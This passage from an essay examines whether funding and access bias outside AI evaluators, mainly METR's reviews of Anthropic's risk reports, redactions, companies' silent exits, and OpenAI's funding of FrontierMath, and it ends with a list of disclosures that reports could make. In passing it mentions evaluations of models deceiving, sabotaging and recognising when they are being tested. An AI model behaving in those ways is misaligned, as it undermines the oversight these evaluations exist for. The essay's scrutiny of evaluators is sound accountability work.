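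The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was smaller and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic again had a veto but redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change any of METR's conclusions. thezvi's summary, in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

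In each of these reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. The simpler explanation is that the risk really was low, though a suspicious reader could see the pattern as a way for METR to look tough without causing the developer much trouble. The absence of a catastrophe since then is little evidence for either explanation. If METR had called a risk "very low" when it was really 2%, there would still have been a 98% chance that nothing happened.

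### The November 2026 assessment

METR came closer to contradicting Anthropic in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low as of July 15, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She read METR's findings and Anthropic's safety policy as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

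On the same day, METR published a longer study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR took no payment for this work but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

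METR also found that Anthropic could have been clearer with the public about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

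The main finding may not have hurt Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the company was preparing for its "Wall Street debut". Investors may like the news that its models are improving twice as fast. The finding could also have helped METR raise money from worried donors. But METR also published figures that weaken the finding, which it could have left out if it mainly wanted to alarm people. Its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis.

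Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than it has over the reports of METR's embedded team. METR disclosed the redactions and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

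That defence is plausible, but it means readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR itself thought some of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. METR's refusal of a fee probably matters more here than it would for a test that anyone could repeat.

### What METR left out to keep good relations

The best evidence that an unpaid evaluator limits what it publishes is METR's own account of its work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR prepared a private report for each company, which then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

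Until a company approved the disclosure of any of its information, it could leave without METR telling the public. The four companies named in the report stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had left after seeing an alarming private report about itself. Such an exit could make the industry look safer than it is, because the company with the most embarrassing results would have the most reason to leave.

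METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this is partly why it offered them the silent exit. This dependence also affected smaller decisions. METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and mentioned them in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report lost some interesting supporting details this way, and METR did not tell readers where. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, although a regulator might want such comparisons.

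METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It gives these omissions as an example of how its need for good relationships affected the report, so it was probably stricter about criticism than about praise. However, METR doesn't say how it treated flattering claims that were just as weak. If it cut those too, the omissions were ordinary editing and didn't bias the report.

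METR believes none of this distorted its findings: "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." That may well be true, since METR says the missing claims had little to do with the core assessment. But METR is judging its own restraint, and nobody outside can see what it left out. It still deserves credit for the admission, because an evaluator that has published nothing about its compromises may have made more of them.

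### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A developer's funding of FrontierMath damaged trust mainly because hardly anyone knew about it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and Epoch kept most of the problems private so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

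On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI's access to most of the problems and their solutions became widely known in January 2025. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

Critics objected that OpenAI could study a test that its competitors could not see, and that the public had only a verbal promise that OpenAI wasn't using the answers. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, conceded that Epoch had been wrong not to be more open. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

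Epoch then explained publicly who owned the problems and who could see them. It arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, so that it could check whether models did worse on those. It also promised to tell future contributors more clearly at the outset who was funding a project and who would have access to their work.

In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since updated the set of problems, so the gap between the two scores does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch published the result even though it was awkward for OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark.

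OpenAI paid to build a test, not to evaluate a particular model, so this was not a paid evaluation in the usual sense. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. If Epoch had named its funder in November, people could still have objected to OpenAI's access, but the mathematicians could have considered the funding when deciding whether to take part, and other researchers would have read the 25% score more cautiously from the start.

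### Why these cases can't measure bias

These cases are well known and may not be representative of evaluators' other work. Nobody can count the reports that developers blocked, the engagements that ended early or the criticisms that evaluators dropped before anyone outside saw a draft. It is public knowledge that METR removed eight objections to Anthropic's sabotage report only because METR chose to disclose it. If another evaluator had dropped as many without saying so, its final review would have made it seem more satisfied with the developer than it was at first.

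The evaluators also study different things. Apollo puts models in situations that might lead them to deceive, and a single vivid example can make headlines. METR's reviews judge whether a long written argument supports its conclusion. If Apollo reports more alarming behaviour than METR, that may be because Apollo looks for it. Both worried about Opus 4.6 recognising tests, but Apollo was trying to find out how the model behaved, while METR was judging whether the overall risk was low. Apollo could therefore withhold judgment while METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, without either being more lenient.

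Payment is also hard to establish for individual reports. The table covers the main cases above.

| Work | Is payment documented? | Awkward finding for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | No; Apollo generally charges | Advised against releasing that version |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | No; Apollo generally charges | Declined to give a formal assessment |
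| METR on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Covered by METR's general refusal of fees | Several supporting claims were weak |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Covered by METR's general refusal of fees | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| METR on the pace of progress at Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes: no fee, but free tokens | Progress had roughly doubled in speed |
| Epoch on o3, April 2025 | Yes: OpenAI had funded the benchmark | A score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's 25% |

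Even with perfect disclosure, there may be too few evaluations to detect a moderate bias. Suppose unpaid evaluators report a serious problem in 30% of engagements, and a fee lowers this to 20%. A researcher would need about 290 engagements of each kind, or 580 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The ICML survey found only about 166 outside evaluations, including those by governments. This calculation also assumes, incorrectly, that paid and unpaid evaluators test similar models for similar problems.

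A developer could produce better evidence by giving a paid and an unpaid evaluator the same model, question, access and deadline, and letting both publish. One such pair would prove little, but twenty or thirty might be enough to reveal a large difference between their results.

### What each report should disclose

Until someone runs that kind of comparison, readers have to judge reports one at a time, and most reports disclose little about payment. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they disclosed nine kinds of information, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The lowest average, 0.15, was for "integrity", which covers how the developer chose the evaluator and who paid.

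Only three reports scored above zero on integrity, and developers wrote all three. The seven reports by Apollo, METR and government institutes all scored zero. The scores measure only what a report includes, so a zero doesn't mean anyone behaved badly. METR could presumably have raised its score by stating that it had taken no fee. METR has since become more open, and began its November assessment with a statement about redactions.

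*Audit Cards* recommends that evaluators explain who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. They should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Putting this together with the cases above, a reader would want a report to disclose:

- the evaluators' relevant expertise, and any recent or prospective job with the developer or its competitors
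- how the developer chose the evaluator, whether it paid a fee, and roughly what share of the evaluator's annual income came from that fee and any other business with the developer
- the value of any free model use, and whether the evaluator also used it for other work
- who chose the question, and which planned tests the evaluator dropped
- which versions of the model the evaluator had, for how long, with what usage limits, and what it asked for and didn't get
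- whether the developer could approve, redact or comment on the text, and what changed after it saw a draft
- which conclusions depend on redacted evidence or on the developer's word
- who reviewed the methods, and how readers can report an error

Most of this would fit on a page and reveal nothing about the model's design. Exact fees may be commercially sensitive, but an evaluator could give a range, such as 5% to 10% of its annual income. Dropped tests and changes between drafts are harder to disclose credibly, because an evaluator could easily leave out the embarrassing ones. Publishing both versions, as METR did in March, is more convincing than describing the changes.

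Evaluators can't make all these disclosures on their own if their contracts are confidential, as OpenAI's appear to be. OpenAI could give all its evaluators permission in advance to reveal their fees, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so.
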